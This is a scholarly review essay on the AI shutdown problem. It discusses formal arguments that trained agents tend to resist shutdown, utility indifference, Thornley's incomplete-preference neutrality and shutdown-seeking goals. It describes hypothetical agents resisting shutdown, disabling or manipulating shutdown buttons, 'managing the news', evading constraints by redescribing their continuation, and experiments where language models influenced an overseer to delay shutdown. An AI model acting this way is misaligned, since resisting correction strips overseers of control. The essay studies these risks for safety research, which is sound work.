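Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that training could have produced. Training rarely determines an agent's goal completely. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit that training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

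Krakovna and Kramar call a goal compatible with training if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals, each with equal probability. They then place the agent in a new state where it can either shut down or do something else, and from which it can reach only states it never visited in training. Training does not constrain the rewards of unvisited states, so swapping two of those rewards in a compatible goal always gives another compatible goal.

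The important swap is between shutdown and a recurrent state, which is one that the agent can keep returning to. In this model the agent receives shutdown's reward only once, but receives the recurrent state's reward on every visit. Let *V* be the number of visits, with later visits counting for less because of discounting. For a state that the agent can enter at once and never leave,

*V = 1/(1 − γ)*

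so *V* is 10 when *γ* is 0.9. Suppose that shutdown has a reward of 10 and the recurrent state a reward of 0.5.

| | Value of shutdown | Value of the recurrent state | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 10 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | To shut down |
| After the swap | 0.5 | 10 × 10 = 100 | To continue |

The swap works in general if no reward is negative and *V* is above 1. If shutdown was the best choice before the swap, it must have had the larger of the two rewards, which the agent can collect repeatedly after the swap. With *n* suitable recurrent states, every compatible goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* partners that favour avoiding it. So among compatible goals that favour one choice over the other, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) favour avoiding shutdown, the same fraction as in the toy case. A higher *γ* brings more states above the threshold for *V*, which raises *n*.

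The result depends on the ban on negative rewards. If shutdown has a reward of −1 and the recurrent state −2, the agent compares −1 with a total of −20 and shuts down. After the swap, it compares −2 with a total of −10 and still shuts down. Krakovna and Kramar list the ban and the equal likelihood of compatible goals among their simplifying assumptions, and call for work on how likely the assumptions are to hold.

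### Whether training leaves these goals equally likely

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the assumption that compatible goals are equally likely. He imagines someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended. They could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. A decent person will almost certainly walk away, even if they have never seen an albino snake, and mentioning more options barely changes that. If all compatible goals were equally likely, an AI agent would walk away with a probability of at most one half, which would fall with every option added. But AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, so a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal albino ones. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may well honour them in new ones.

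This is a good reason not to use *n*/(*n* + 1) as a forecast for a real system. However, the CoinRun agent also carried over a lesson from its training, and it was the wrong one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) responds that many similar examples come from very simple systems, and argues that broader training makes such errors less likely. In one example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad suggested this strategy to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which rejected it as inefficient. The answer shows that the model could recognise the intended goal, but is weak evidence of how it would act.

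The best reply to Thorstad's objection is that the result doesn't need the goals to be exactly equally likely. Suppose that training makes each goal that favours shutdown *k* times as likely as each of its *n* partners. Then

*P(the agent favours shutdown) = k/(k + n)*

With 99 partners, the chance changes as follows.

| How strongly training favours shutdown (*k*) | Chance that the agent favours shutdown |
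|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

A tenfold bias towards shutdown would still leave the agent very likely to resist. But a general lesson can produce a much larger bias. If a decent person has a 99.9% chance of walking away from the snake, and the other three options share the remaining 0.1% equally, walking away is about 3,000 times as likely as each of them. The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent has learned a lesson that covers shutdown. Thorstad accepts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that current training may give systems little experience of shutdown requests, and that more experience would make them safer. If systems have so little experience, the equal-likelihood assumption is less far-fetched.

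Training could also favour goals that oppose shutdown, which would make *k* less than 1. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an advanced system with undesirable goals would behave well in training if it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. That behaviour would earn a high reward, which would reinforce the goals behind it. The paper assumes that the system already has such goals and understands its situation, so it explains how this could happen but does not show how common it would be.

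### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow asks what follows from random desires without assuming that survival leaves more options open. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has desires about whole ways the world might be, including which action she takes. He treats her desires as a random sample if they meet three conditions. First, she is not expected to value any possible world more than any other. Second, the value she gives a world is as likely to be above the expected value by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Third, learning how much she values some worlds gives no information about how much she values the rest.

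Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. If her only options are to live or to die, there is a 50% chance that she prefers to die. With three or more options, some can be more likely to be chosen than others, but each of *n* options has at least a 1/2^(*n* − 1) chance of being her choice, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four.

Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance, which he derives by further assuming that values follow a normal distribution. The value of an action with many possible outcomes is an average over all of them, so the action is rarely very good or very bad to Sia. An action with one certain outcome can be extremely good, so it is more often the best available.

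In many decisions, Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires, which supports Bostrom's claim about goal-content integrity. Her remaining bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for others, waiting lets her choose the best of the later prizes, which is probably better than today's.

These biases do not include one towards self-preservation, although they sometimes favour it. If staying alive gives Sia 99 further options and dying gives her none, the bias towards more choices favours survival, as in the toy case. But Gallow describes a game of Russian roulette in which the same bias favours risking death. Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of being killed. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again.

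Suppose there are at most ten rounds. Sia can take the safe option at any one of the ten choices or play every time, so she has 11 possible plans. Only one begins with the safe option, so if she is equally likely to adopt any of them, the chance that she plays the first round is 10/11, or about 91%. This ignores the bias against leaving things to chance, which makes her less likely to adopt plans with more roulette. In an online discussion of a decision where these two biases conflict, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger. He also suggests in the paper that keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life, in which case the bias against leaving things to chance would favour death.

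Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both find that randomly chosen goals favour keeping options open. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as the loss of every other option, while Gallow allows for decisions in which the dangerous action leads to more choices. He knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face, so his results do not give an overall chance that it will protect itself.

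Critics can also question how Gallow spreads probability over desires, though he asked in the same discussion which distribution they would use instead. Independence is the condition most open to doubt, because real goals tend to value similar worlds similarly. An agent that values a world with a million paperclips almost certainly values one with a million and one.

Tarsney, who replies to both Gallow and Thorstad, defends treating outcomes even-handedly to represent ignorance about an agent's goals. In his model, any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any other assignment of the same values. He concludes that power is useful for most goals in at least some sense, but that no suitable measure of power can rank every pair of options. The usefulness of power therefore gives no prediction in many situations, though he expects it to give better predictions for agents with a good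 chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### How the description of shutdown changes the count

Treating outcomes even-handedly still requires deciding what they are and what values they can have. In the toy case, the reward for shutdown is drawn from the same distribution as every other reward, but it could instead be fixed at 0. Then, as in the results about the deaths of ideal agents, shutdown is always the best choice when all the alternatives have negative rewards, and never when they all have positive ones. The table shows how this choice of values affects the share of goals that favours shutdown, when each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

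| How the rewards are set | One alternative | Nine alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and the alternatives share one range | 50% | 10% |
| Shutdown at 0, alternatives from 0 to 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Shutdown at 0, alternatives from −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Shutdown at 0, alternatives from −3 to 1 | 75% | 8% |
| Shutdown at 0, alternatives from −1 to 0 | 100% | 100% |

When the values of the *n* alternatives range from −1 to 1, shutdown, worth 0, is best only if they are all negative. The probability of this is 1/2^*n*, which equals Gallow's lower limit for a decision with *n* + 1 options. An option with a fixed, middling value is best only when every alternative turns out worse, so adding alternatives lowers its chance of being best relative to that of an option whose value could turn out to be very high.

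No row is correct for every agent. Shutdown may have a value of 0 for an agent that, like AIXI, cares only about collecting rewards. If an agent's goal concerns the outside world, the value of shutdown depends on what happens there afterwards, and could be high or low.

The share also depends on how often the agent receives each reward. Turner and colleagues let shutdown's reward recur at every step, while Krakovna and Kramar count it once. Suppose the agent has one alternative to shutdown, both rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the alternative's discounted visits add up to 10. If shutdown's reward recurs just as often, half of all goals favour shutdown. If the agent receives it only once, shutdown's reward must be more than ten times the alternative's, which is true of 5% of goals.

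Even the number of alternatives depends on how the modeller describes the situation. A robot that can settle in any of ten rooms or shut down has a 1/11 (9%) chance of favouring shutdown. If the modeller divides each room into 100 spots and gives each spot an independent reward, the chance falls to 1/1,001 (0.1%), though the robot and the rooms are the same. Few goals would value two neighbouring spots independently. Dividing shutdown into many versions, one for each state the robot might leave the house in, would raise the chance.

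The argument from counting goals is most persuasive when an agent that survives can reach many outcomes that differ in ways plausibly relevant to a goal, and immediate shutdown leads to only one. Most goals then favour staying on for now under any rule that treats the outcomes alike. Showing that most goals favour survival in general would also require justifying a particular list of outcomes and a particular value for shutdown.

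### From conceivable goals to trained agents

Even if everyone agreed on what share of conceivable goals favours survival, the probability that a trained system has such a goal could be very different. Most strings of letters that people print are English sentences, even though such sentences are a tiny fraction of all possible strings. Similarly, designers could aim for an agent that favours shutdown and usually succeed, even if only one conceivable goal in a thousand favoured it.

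Turner and colleagues accept this limit. They would expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions, but they note that AI designers usually try to specify a good one, and that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to find. A trained system also may not pursue the reward function its designers specified. Clark reports that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. Clark regards it as an open empirical question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

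Gallow assumes that an AI's desires are random mainly for the sake of argument. He thinks it is fair to object that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to have any other desire.

The share of possible goals that favour survival could still matter when training fails. Tarsney argues that if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, designers who can't be sure they have instilled the goal they wanted shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that a new agent lacks this tendency. He is unsure how hard it will be to instil the right goals.

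How far this argument applies to survival depends on how training fails. Suppose designers want a robot that accepts being switched off, and they succeed nine times out of ten. If the failures are scattered across all conceivable goals, and 99% of those goals favour staying on, about 10% of the robots will have such a goal. But a failure may be a near miss, like Thorstad's example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. If only a fifth of the failures favour staying on, the figure falls to 2%, even though 99% of conceivable goals still favour survival.

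## Whether an agent can have no preference about being shut down

If designers could build an agent with no preference between continuing and shutting down, they would not need to know what share of possible goals favours survival. Final indifference is fairly easy to specify, since designers only have to avoid making the agent value survival for its own sake. Overall indifference is harder, because it depends on everything else the agent values and on what it expects to happen if it stays on. A small change in either can create a preference.

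### What existential indifference leaves in place

Mao proposes existential indifference as a target for designers. An agent that meets this condition has no final preference about whether it continues to exist, but it can still have strong instrumental reasons to keep running. If the agent can't calculate how much its operation helps its goal, Mao requires it to judge its continuation by the same standards of evidence as anything else, without a bias in its own favour.

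Mao's main example is an AI that has spent five years preserving and expanding human knowledge. An ordinary goal-directed system might exaggerate how indispensable it is or withhold information that would make it easier to replace. An existentially indifferent one would admit its limitations and help a better successor take over. But Mao accepts that it might resist a shutdown it judged unjustified, because continuing to run would better serve its goal. If its operators thought a new system was better and the AI honestly disagreed, it would have a reason to oppose them.

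Mao therefore adds a "Truncated Self-Reference Constraint", which stops the agent from treating its own existence as a variable when it reasons about how to achieve its goal. It may not treat its continued operation as a resource to protect. Mao intends this as a limit on how the agent can plan rather than a preference, because a strong enough reason could outweigh a preference.

If the constraint worked, the knowledge-preserving AI could not reason its way to resisting shutdown. Mao admits that a capable agent might evade it by describing its continued operation in other terms, such as "task continuity" or "resource availability". Forbidding every variable that rises and falls with the agent's operation would prevent this, but nobody has shown how to do that, or shown that the constraint would survive if the agent modified itself. Mao's experiment on how language models write about endings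 does not test the constraint.

A constraint that broad could also make the agent less useful. If its operators plan to switch it off on Tuesday for maintenance, it should hand over urgent work on Monday, which requires taking its own absence into account. Designers would need to allow this kind of planning while forbidding plans to prevent the shutdown.

### Making the two outcomes equal

Another approach lets the agent reason about shutdown but adjusts its utilities so that it has nothing to gain or lose from it. Armstrong proposed this idea, called utility indifference, and Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues examined it in *Corrigibility* (2015). Their agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It has two utility functions. *U_N* represents its normal goal, and *U_S* gives high scores to shutting down.

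Simply switching from *U_N* to *U_S* when someone presses the button does not work. If the agent expects 10 from its normal goal and 6 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects 12 from shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself. Utility indifference adds a correcting term *C* to the shutdown case:

*U = U_N* if nobody presses the button

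*U = U_S + C* if somebody presses it

*C = E(U_N | not pressed) − E(U_S | pressed)*

where *E* stands for the expected value, given the agent's first action. With expectations of 10 and 6, *C* is 4, and both cases are worth 10. If the agent's normal prospects improve to 11, *C* rises to 5 and the two cases are equal again. Once somebody has pressed the button, *C* is a fixed amount that the agent can no longer change, so it does best to follow *U_S* and shut down.

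Because the correction makes the pressed case always worth as much as the unpressed one, the agent makes its first choice as if nobody would ever press the button. It therefore has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire corrodes and repairing it would take any effort, the agent will leave it broken. It also has no reason to make sure that any new agents it builds will shut down, and it will leave out that behaviour if doing so saves even a few resources. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* recounts that Soares and colleagues also required a "corrigible" agent, one that lets people correct it, to repair safety measures and to preserve people's control as the system changes.

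"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) reports another failure, an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose an agent is about to learn whether a project will be worth 10 or 2, with equal chances. If button presses have nothing to do with the project, the agent's expected value when nobody presses is 6. But if it first builds a device that presses the button whenever the news is bad, the button stays unpressed only when the news is good. The expected value without a press rises to 10, and the correcting term makes the pressed cases count as 10 too. The agent would build the device, although the project is no more likely to succeed. So the agent can be indifferent to whether somebody presses the button, given what it has done, and still care about arranging when that happens.

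Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

### Why a tie is so easy to break

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) whether these difficulties are limited to one design. He wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems identify conditions under which an agent will try to prevent or cause the button press.

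The theorems concern moments when the agent can affect only the chance that somebody presses the button. It can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The first theorem, as Thorstad reconstructs it, assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options it has;
- if it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*;
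- it prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes more;
- it does not mind shifts of probability between outcomes it finds equally good;
- it predicts its own later choices and plans with them in mind;
- it does not care about interfering with the button as such, only about the results.

An agent that meets these conditions will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it interferes to prevent a press, and 90% if it interferes to cause one.

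| Value if nobody presses | Value if somebody presses | Leave the button | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10.1 | 10 | 10.05 | 10.09 | 10.01 |

The third row is the only one in which the agent has no reason to interfere. In the last row, staying on has become 1% better for the agent, perhaps because it has found a slightly faster way to do its work, and its best option is now to prevent a press.

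Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely stay indifferent to being shut down, as in the third row. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or finds them exactly equal. If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. An agent that notices small differences in how well it can do its job will therefore usually prefer one outcome to the other. Utility indifference avoids this by recalculating the correcting term whenever the agent's prospects change, but that causes the failures described above.

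A small preference may not affect what the agent does. The agent in the last row gains only 0.04 by preventing a press, so it would leave the button alone if interfering meant losing 0.05. But Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent will give something up now to influence the button later, and that a more patient agent will give up more. In the first row, preventing a press gains 0.8. If the press would come ten steps from now, and each step's delay reduces the value of a gain by 10%, the agent will give up as much as 0.28 today. If each step reduces it by only 1%, the agent will give up as much as 0.72. Long projects require patience, so designers can't simply remove it.

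### What a request to shut down changes

Thorstad accepts most of these conditions for the sake of argument, but thinks the theorem leaves out something important, which is that nobody in Thornley's model asks the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it there, but drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it, and a conditional preference for leaving it if his owner has asked him not to eat it.

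A request to shut down can affect an agent by changing what it believes, because people who urgently ask a machine to stop may know of a danger it has missed. Suppose continuing is normally worth 10 to an agent, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that continuing will lead to a catastrophe, continuing is worth about 9. If the request raises that estimate to 5%, continuing is worth −40.5, and the agent prefers to shut down, as it would at any estimate above about 1%.

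A request can also change which outcomes are available. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes may see nothing wrong with disabling a button that nobody wants to use, but object to disabling the button just after someone has asked the agent to stop. That agent violates the last of Thornley's conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is based on the idea that a request carries information. A robot is considering an action but does not know whether a person wants it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, and the robot wants whatever is best for them. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the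 person knows which case it is and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the action goes ahead only when it is good for them.

Sven Neth, in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), gives two reasons why an AI might not defer in this way. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The numbers in the example show why the second reason matters. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, then

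*value of waiting = 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e*

At an error rate of 40%, this falls to 2, the same as acting at once. Above that rate, the robot does better by ignoring the person. A robot that was already certain its action was good would have nothing to learn from the person, so any chance of human error would give it a reason to act at once.

Thorstad's reply is strongest for agents that care at least somewhat about the same things people do. A paperclip maximiser can learn from a request that people are unhappy, but it has no reason to stop unless their unhappiness means fewer paperclips. Thorstad says that anyone relying on such examples must argue that future agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to do everything people want, and hard to train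 it to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that his dog "does not always do what I want, but he will not eat me", and that an agent can likewise fall well short of perfect obedience without being willing to cause a catastrophe after a clear warning.

An agent may also anticipate a shutdown request and avoid receiving it, as a dog that obeys when told to drop something may learn to eat it where nobody is looking. An agent that treats requests as evidence of dangers it has missed has a reason to let people make them. But an agent that values continuing, and feels bound by requests only once it receives them, has a reason to stop people from asking. Designers would also need to give it a preference about whether people can ask.

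Thorstad's solution gives the agent a strong preference for shutting down in some circumstances, rather than making it indifferent. He doesn't object if the agent encourages people to shut it down when it is about to cause a catastrophe. Thornley is looking for protection that would still work if designers failed to make the agent care about people at all.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

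Thornley's solution is to give up complete preferences. He compares this to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and who may still have none after chocolate chips are added to improve the mint. If the person had valued the two flavours exactly equally, they would now prefer the mint. Thornley proposes to train agents to lack a preference in this way between any two possible lives of different lengths, where a life ends when the agent shuts down, so that no improvement to either life would create a preference. Between lives of the same length, the agent can have whatever preferences make it useful.

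Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and has no preference between them if it would choose at random. This makes the proposal testable, but an agent that chooses at random between a short life and a long one might resist shutdown half the time.

Thornley replies that, in the real world, somebody might shut an agent down today, tomorrow or next year, whatever it does. Its choices can therefore change how likely each lifespan is, but not which lifespans are possible. He argues that a competent agent with no preference between lifespans will not give up anything to shift probability from one to another. He compares the agent to a customer who likes all ice cream flavours equally and is about to spin a wheel that decides which one they win. The customer has no reason to bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel.

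In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can either allow a shutdown or resist it, using effort that would otherwise have made one paperclip.

| Choice | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of shutting down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

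An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it 1.8 rather than 1.2. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs compares the two choices separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown is better for it whether it shuts down early or late, so it always allows the shutdown, even though its goal is as badly misaligned as the ordinary maximiser's.

Sometimes one choice is better for an early shutdown and another for a late one. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe a stronger condition, called Neutrality+, that covers these cases. The agent chooses *X* over *Y* if

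*Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)*

where *u(X | l)* is the expected utility of *X* if the agent's life has length *l*, and the sum runs over all the lengths that are possible. The chances of the different lengths do not appear in the formula. In the paperclip example, with one unit of utility per paperclip, allowing shutdown scores 4 and resisting scores 2. An agent that follows this rule behaves roughly as a person would who was certain that nothing they did could affect when they died.

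The argument requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off at one or more trajectory lengths and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could use to pursue its goals. He allows for some exceptions. A paperclip maximiser might accidentally block the only off switch by building its factory on top of it, because that was the best site. Thornley suggests having several switches in different places.

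Two of the problems with utility indifference also arise, in milder forms, for neutral agents. A neutral agent may still build other agents that resist shutdown, if building them serves its goals no matter when it is shut down. Thornley answers that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not give up resources to hide what it was building. A neutral agent may also try to manage the news, for instance by building a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if a coin lands heads. Thornley expects such arrangements to be rare because they use resources, but they are possible.

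Philosophers also object that a trader can sometimes lead an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of exchanges until it has paid for something it could have had for free. An agent that noticed this danger might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to a plan in this way irrational, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

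### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed two measures of success and tried the idea on very simple agents. Their measure of neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which measures how unpredictable the choice is:

*Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)*

where *Pr(L = l)* is the probability that the agent's life has length *l*. An agent that chooses each of two lengths half the time scores 1 bit, the maximum for two lengths. One that chooses them 90% and 10% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. The other measure, usefulness, is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, compared with the best it could have done in a life of the length it chose.

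Cullen and colleagues tested whether more capable agents could learn this behaviour and apply it in new situations. Their agents move around grids of at most five squares by five, collecting coins of different values before a timer shuts them down. Each grid has a button that delays the shutdown by a set number of steps. In one example, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time. A perfectly neutral and useful agent presses it half the time and always takes the most valuable coin it can reach in time.

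To teach this, the researchers run each agent through the same grid 32 times and reduce its reward when it repeats itself. The reward for a coin of value *c* is

*λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m*

where *i* is the number of the current run, *a* is how many earlier runs had the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a life of that length, and *λ* was 0.9 for these agents. With two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice on the second run has its reward multiplied by 0.95, while one that switches has it multiplied by 1.05. If it chose the same length all 32 times, the multiplier on the last run would be about 0.2. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is choose at random. Dividing by *m* means that the best short life earns as much as the best long one.

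They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with designs the agents had not seen. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, reward for varying length | 0.742 | 0.747 |
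| A2C, reward for varying length | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that chose one length 79% of the time and the other 21% would score a neutrality of 0.747, so these agents were far from perfectly neutral. But unlike the ordinary agents, they chose at random in grids they had never seen. They were less useful than the ordinary agents on the training grids but more useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

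The grids test only whether an agent chooses at random between known lengths. Thornley's argument for safety also depends on the claim that such an agent will not accept a loss to change its chances of shutdown. Cullen and colleagues first tried to test this on a small language model, which could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The model did so in 91% of cases after ordinary training and in 47% after the new training. The fall is large, but a model that had merely learned to choose at random would also score about 50%.

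In later experiments, the same researchers fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave them 500 choices like the one in the paperclip table, where delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. Qwen's average probability of choosing the delay fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Both final figures are well below the 0.5 expected from random choice, but a fully neutral model would never choose the delay. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which suggests it had partly learned to leave shutdown alone whatever the consequences.

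### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that these agents give up the benefits of a longer life. He compares them to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off with the extra money whether or not he goes to jail. The man overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent makes the best of each possible length of life without considering that it could bring about a better one.

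The performance that a neutral agent loses has no upper limit. Suppose a grid has one coin worth 1 within reach and 99 more like it that the agent can reach only by pressing the delay button, so the best short life is worth 1 and the best long life 100. An ordinary agent collects 100, while a neutral agent chooses each life half the time and collects 50.5 on average. It would still choose the short life half the time if the long one were worth 10,000. Both agents get a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares each life only with others of the same length. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and thinks designers should not accept it without better evidence that agents will resist shutdown.

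Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. They rely on Thornley's argument that real-world agents, which can never be sure how long they will run, can be useful in the ordinary sense too. Suppose an agent manages its owner's money and can either take $1 now or invest and earn $3 later, if it is still running. Taking the money now earns $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, while investing earns $0 if it comes early and $3 if it comes late. Adding across the two lengths gives $2 for taking the money now and $3 for investing, so an agent that follows Neutrality+ invests. It can plan for a long life, although it won't give anything up to get one. Cullen and colleagues had not yet tested this claim in their grids but said they intended to.

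This answer does not fully resolve Thorstad's objection, as another of Thornley's examples shows. An agent can earn its owner $1 honestly or steal $2. If it works honestly, it has a 99% chance of continuing and earning another $100, but if it steals, it has only a 1% chance. Honest work therefore brings in $100 on average, and theft brings in $3. But a neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Theft yields $2 rather than $1 if shutdown comes early, and $102 rather than $101 if it comes late, so the agent steals. Thornley accepts this as a drawback. He replies that the agent will at least let its owner shut it down, and that the owner can then retrain it to object to theft.

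He also limits the loss by defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. A robot crushed by a car has not shut down in this sense, so a neutral robot can still wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing the road. It is careless only about actions that would make people want to send the signal.

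## Whether an agent that wants to be shut down would be safe

A neutral agent lets people shut it down because it won't give up anything to run for longer. Some researchers would go further and build an agent that wants to be shut down. An agent whose only goal is its own shutdown has no reason to resist anyone who tries to shut it down. The danger is what it might do when nobody is trying to.

### Shutdown as payment for work

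In 2016, Martin and colleagues showed that an ideal agent with only negative rewards seeks its own death, and suggested that this tendency could serve as a "tripwire", a mechanism that stops an AI automatically once it becomes dangerous. Most tripwires require designers to state a condition that the AI must not violate, and a clever enough AI may find a way around it. An agent that wants to die needs no such condition, because once it is competent enough to destroy itself, it will do that instead of improving itself further. But Martin and colleagues also warned that such an agent would be a safety risk in its own right, and that designing a fairly safe way for it to die would be a significant challenge.

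Goldstein and Robinson turned the idea into a full proposal. Designers usually try to give an AI goals that match human goals, which are hard to state and achieve. Goldstein and Robinson would instead give it the goal of being shut down, which people do not share but which is easy to state and reach. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment". An AI that shut down immediately would be useless, so its operators would put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once it had done some work.

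The agent will work only if working is its best route to shutdown. Suppose that each hour of waiting makes shutdown worth 1% less to it, that the job takes ten hours, and that there is a 98% chance the operators will keep their promise. Then

*value of working = 0.98 × 0.99^10 ≈ 0.89*

If the agent were certain to get past the obstacles in an hour, doing so would be worth 0.99, and it would shut down without doing the job. Goldstein and Robinson accept this loss because operators should want to stop an agent with that ability. The agent's choice also depends on how much it trusts the operators. If it gave them only a 50% chance of keeping their word, working would be worth 0.45, and riskier routes would look better.

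Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers an agent that does not have to rely on a promise. Its primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to do something useful. An agent too weak to shut itself down works on the secondary goal because it cannot achieve the primary one. Designers can apply all their other safety techniques to the secondary goal and add the primary goal as a failsafe.

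### A goal that is easier to state and harder to overdo

Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages for the shutdown goal, one of which is that designers can specify it. To train an AI by reward, designers must first define what they want and then write a reward that teaches it, and either step can go wrong. Few people could define human flourishing, and even a reward for a simple aim can teach the wrong behaviour. Designers who wanted an AI to stack Lego bricks rewarded it for the height of a brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick over. For shutdown, designers could measure the AI's use of computing power, put a shutdown button in its training environment and give it a large reward each time it pressed the button. The same goal would suit any job, since each user could offer a shutdown command in return for a different task.

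Shutdown is harder to define for an agent that acts in the physical world. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Corrigibility* (2015) that a program confined to one computer could save itself to disk and turn off the power. But an AI constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately let go of its heavy machinery. If it first had to dismantle what it had built, parts of it would need to run for hours or days. A limit on computing power can therefore define when the agent has stopped without ensuring that it stopped safely.

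A well-chosen reward can also teach the wrong goal. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI trained to make a thousand paperclips that instead learns to make as many as possible. Their proposal makes the goal easier to state but does not guarantee that the AI will learn it.

The second advantage concerns entrenchment, in which an agent keeps spending resources to become more certain that it has reached its goal, like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Goldstein and Robinson trace entrenchment to an agent that maximises expected utility, is never completely certain of any fact that could have been otherwise, and aims to reach at least some amount. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips may therefore go on making extra ones even when it is 99.999% sure that it has succeeded. Wanting exactly a thousand would stop it from making extra paperclips, but not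 from recounting the ones it has. Even a deadline might not prevent entrenchment if the agent was unsure of the date.

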